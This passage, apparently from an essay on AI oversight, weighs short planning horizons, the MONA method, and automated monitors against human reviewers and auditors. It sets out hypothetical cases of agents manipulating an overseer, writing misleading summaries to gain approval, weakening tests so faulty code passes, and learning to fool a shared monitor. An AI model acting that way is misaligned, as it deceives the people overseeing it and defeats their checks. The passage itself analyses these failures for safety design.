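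MATCH's guarantee is also less useful for oversight than for security. If the AI and the overseer have identical payoffs, every mistake lowers both payoffs by the same amount, so the condition holds automatically with β = 1. The condition still allows a lapse in a risky state, where both lose about 50.

### Shortening the AI's planning horizon

If an AI gains from changing its overseer only in the long run, a designer can remove the incentive by making the AI ignore the long run. In the example of Bob from Carroll and colleagues, an AI gained by turning him into a conspiracy theorist over three steps but not over two. With an endless series of steps and a discount factor γ, converting him pays only if

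−100 + 100γ/(1 − γ) > 10/(1 − γ),

which requires γ to be above 0.55. The 0.99 in Overman and Bayati's gridworld is far beyond that.

A short horizon doesn't remove the incentive to influence the overseer when the benefit is immediate. A misleading summary can get the coding agent an approval in the same step, so even an agent that looks only one step ahead has a reason to write it. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier examples of influence incentives with a one-step horizon.

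They also cite work suggesting that a longer horizon can remove some of these incentives. Suppose a misleading summary gains the coding agent one approval today, but the overseer discovers the fault next week and refuses three good proposals while she checks everything twice. An agent that considers only today would mislead her, but planning a month ahead removes the incentive because the agent would lose three approvals to gain one. The best horizon depends on how quickly the overseer discovers the fault, which the designer would also have to know.

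A short-sighted agent may also neglect useful work that pays off later. To address this, *MONA* (2025) proposes that the agent receive, at each step, the immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. The agent still optimises only one step at a time, so it gains nothing now from a reward that its action makes possible later.

A coding agent could weaken a test today so that its faulty code passes tomorrow. With ordinary long-horizon training, tomorrow's reward would reinforce that change. This method gives the agent credit for the change only if the overseer thinks weakening the test is a good idea. The agent also gets no credit for a good preparatory step that she doesn't understand.

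The method protects against plans the overseer can't follow, but it relies more heavily on her judgement of each step. If she approves 86% of plainly dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, she is unlikely to judge an action's future value much better. An agent trained on her estimates would also have an incentive to make its actions look promising.

### Handing routine review to automated monitors

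An automated monitor is much easier to treat as stationary and known than a human, because it doesn't get tired and a company can test it on as many cases as it can label. It can also be more accurate. Anthropic's full automated check misses 17% of overreaching actions. With free checks and that monitor's error rates, the coding agent's proposals would be worth about 6.9 each on average, compared with about 1.8 if it asked a human as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. For every 100 proposals, 3.4 harmful actions would run instead of about 17.

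But the company now has to make the same assumptions about the monitor. The monitor's response function changes whenever the company updates it. Its error rates apply only to the kinds of harm in the test set, and a new version of the agent may produce other kinds. If developers train the agent on the monitor's verdicts, they reward it for whatever fools the monitor. And if thousands of agents share one monitor, its blind spots affect all of them, whereas human reviewers differ in what they miss.

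A monitor that is weaker than the agent may also judge its work poorly. Overman and Bayati cite research which found that weaker language models can judge stronger ones effectively in some settings, but not when the gap in ability is too large. Their own experiment with language models provides little evidence about this, even though a model played the human. Claude Opus 4.5 both built the scenarios and decided which steps were risky, so the simulated human never faced a danger that an AI had not already identified.

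A company could send whatever the monitor flags to a person for review, but this can undo much of the monitor's benefit. If the reviewer caught only 13.6% of the flagged harmful actions, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, about 89% of all harmful actions would run, compared with 17% if the monitor blocked everything it flagged. A reviewer who knows an action was flagged would probably do better than the testers, but she would have to catch nearly every flagged harmful action to match automatic blocking. She can help by allowing harmless actions that the monitor flagged by mistake.

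Someone also has to check what the monitor lets through. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor misses 17% of those, only about one in 5,900 approved actions is harmful. A person auditing a random sample at 39 seconds per review would take about 63 hours on average to reach each missed harmful action, and would still have to recognise it. These actions become rarer as the monitor improves, and people catch a smaller share of targets when targets are rare.
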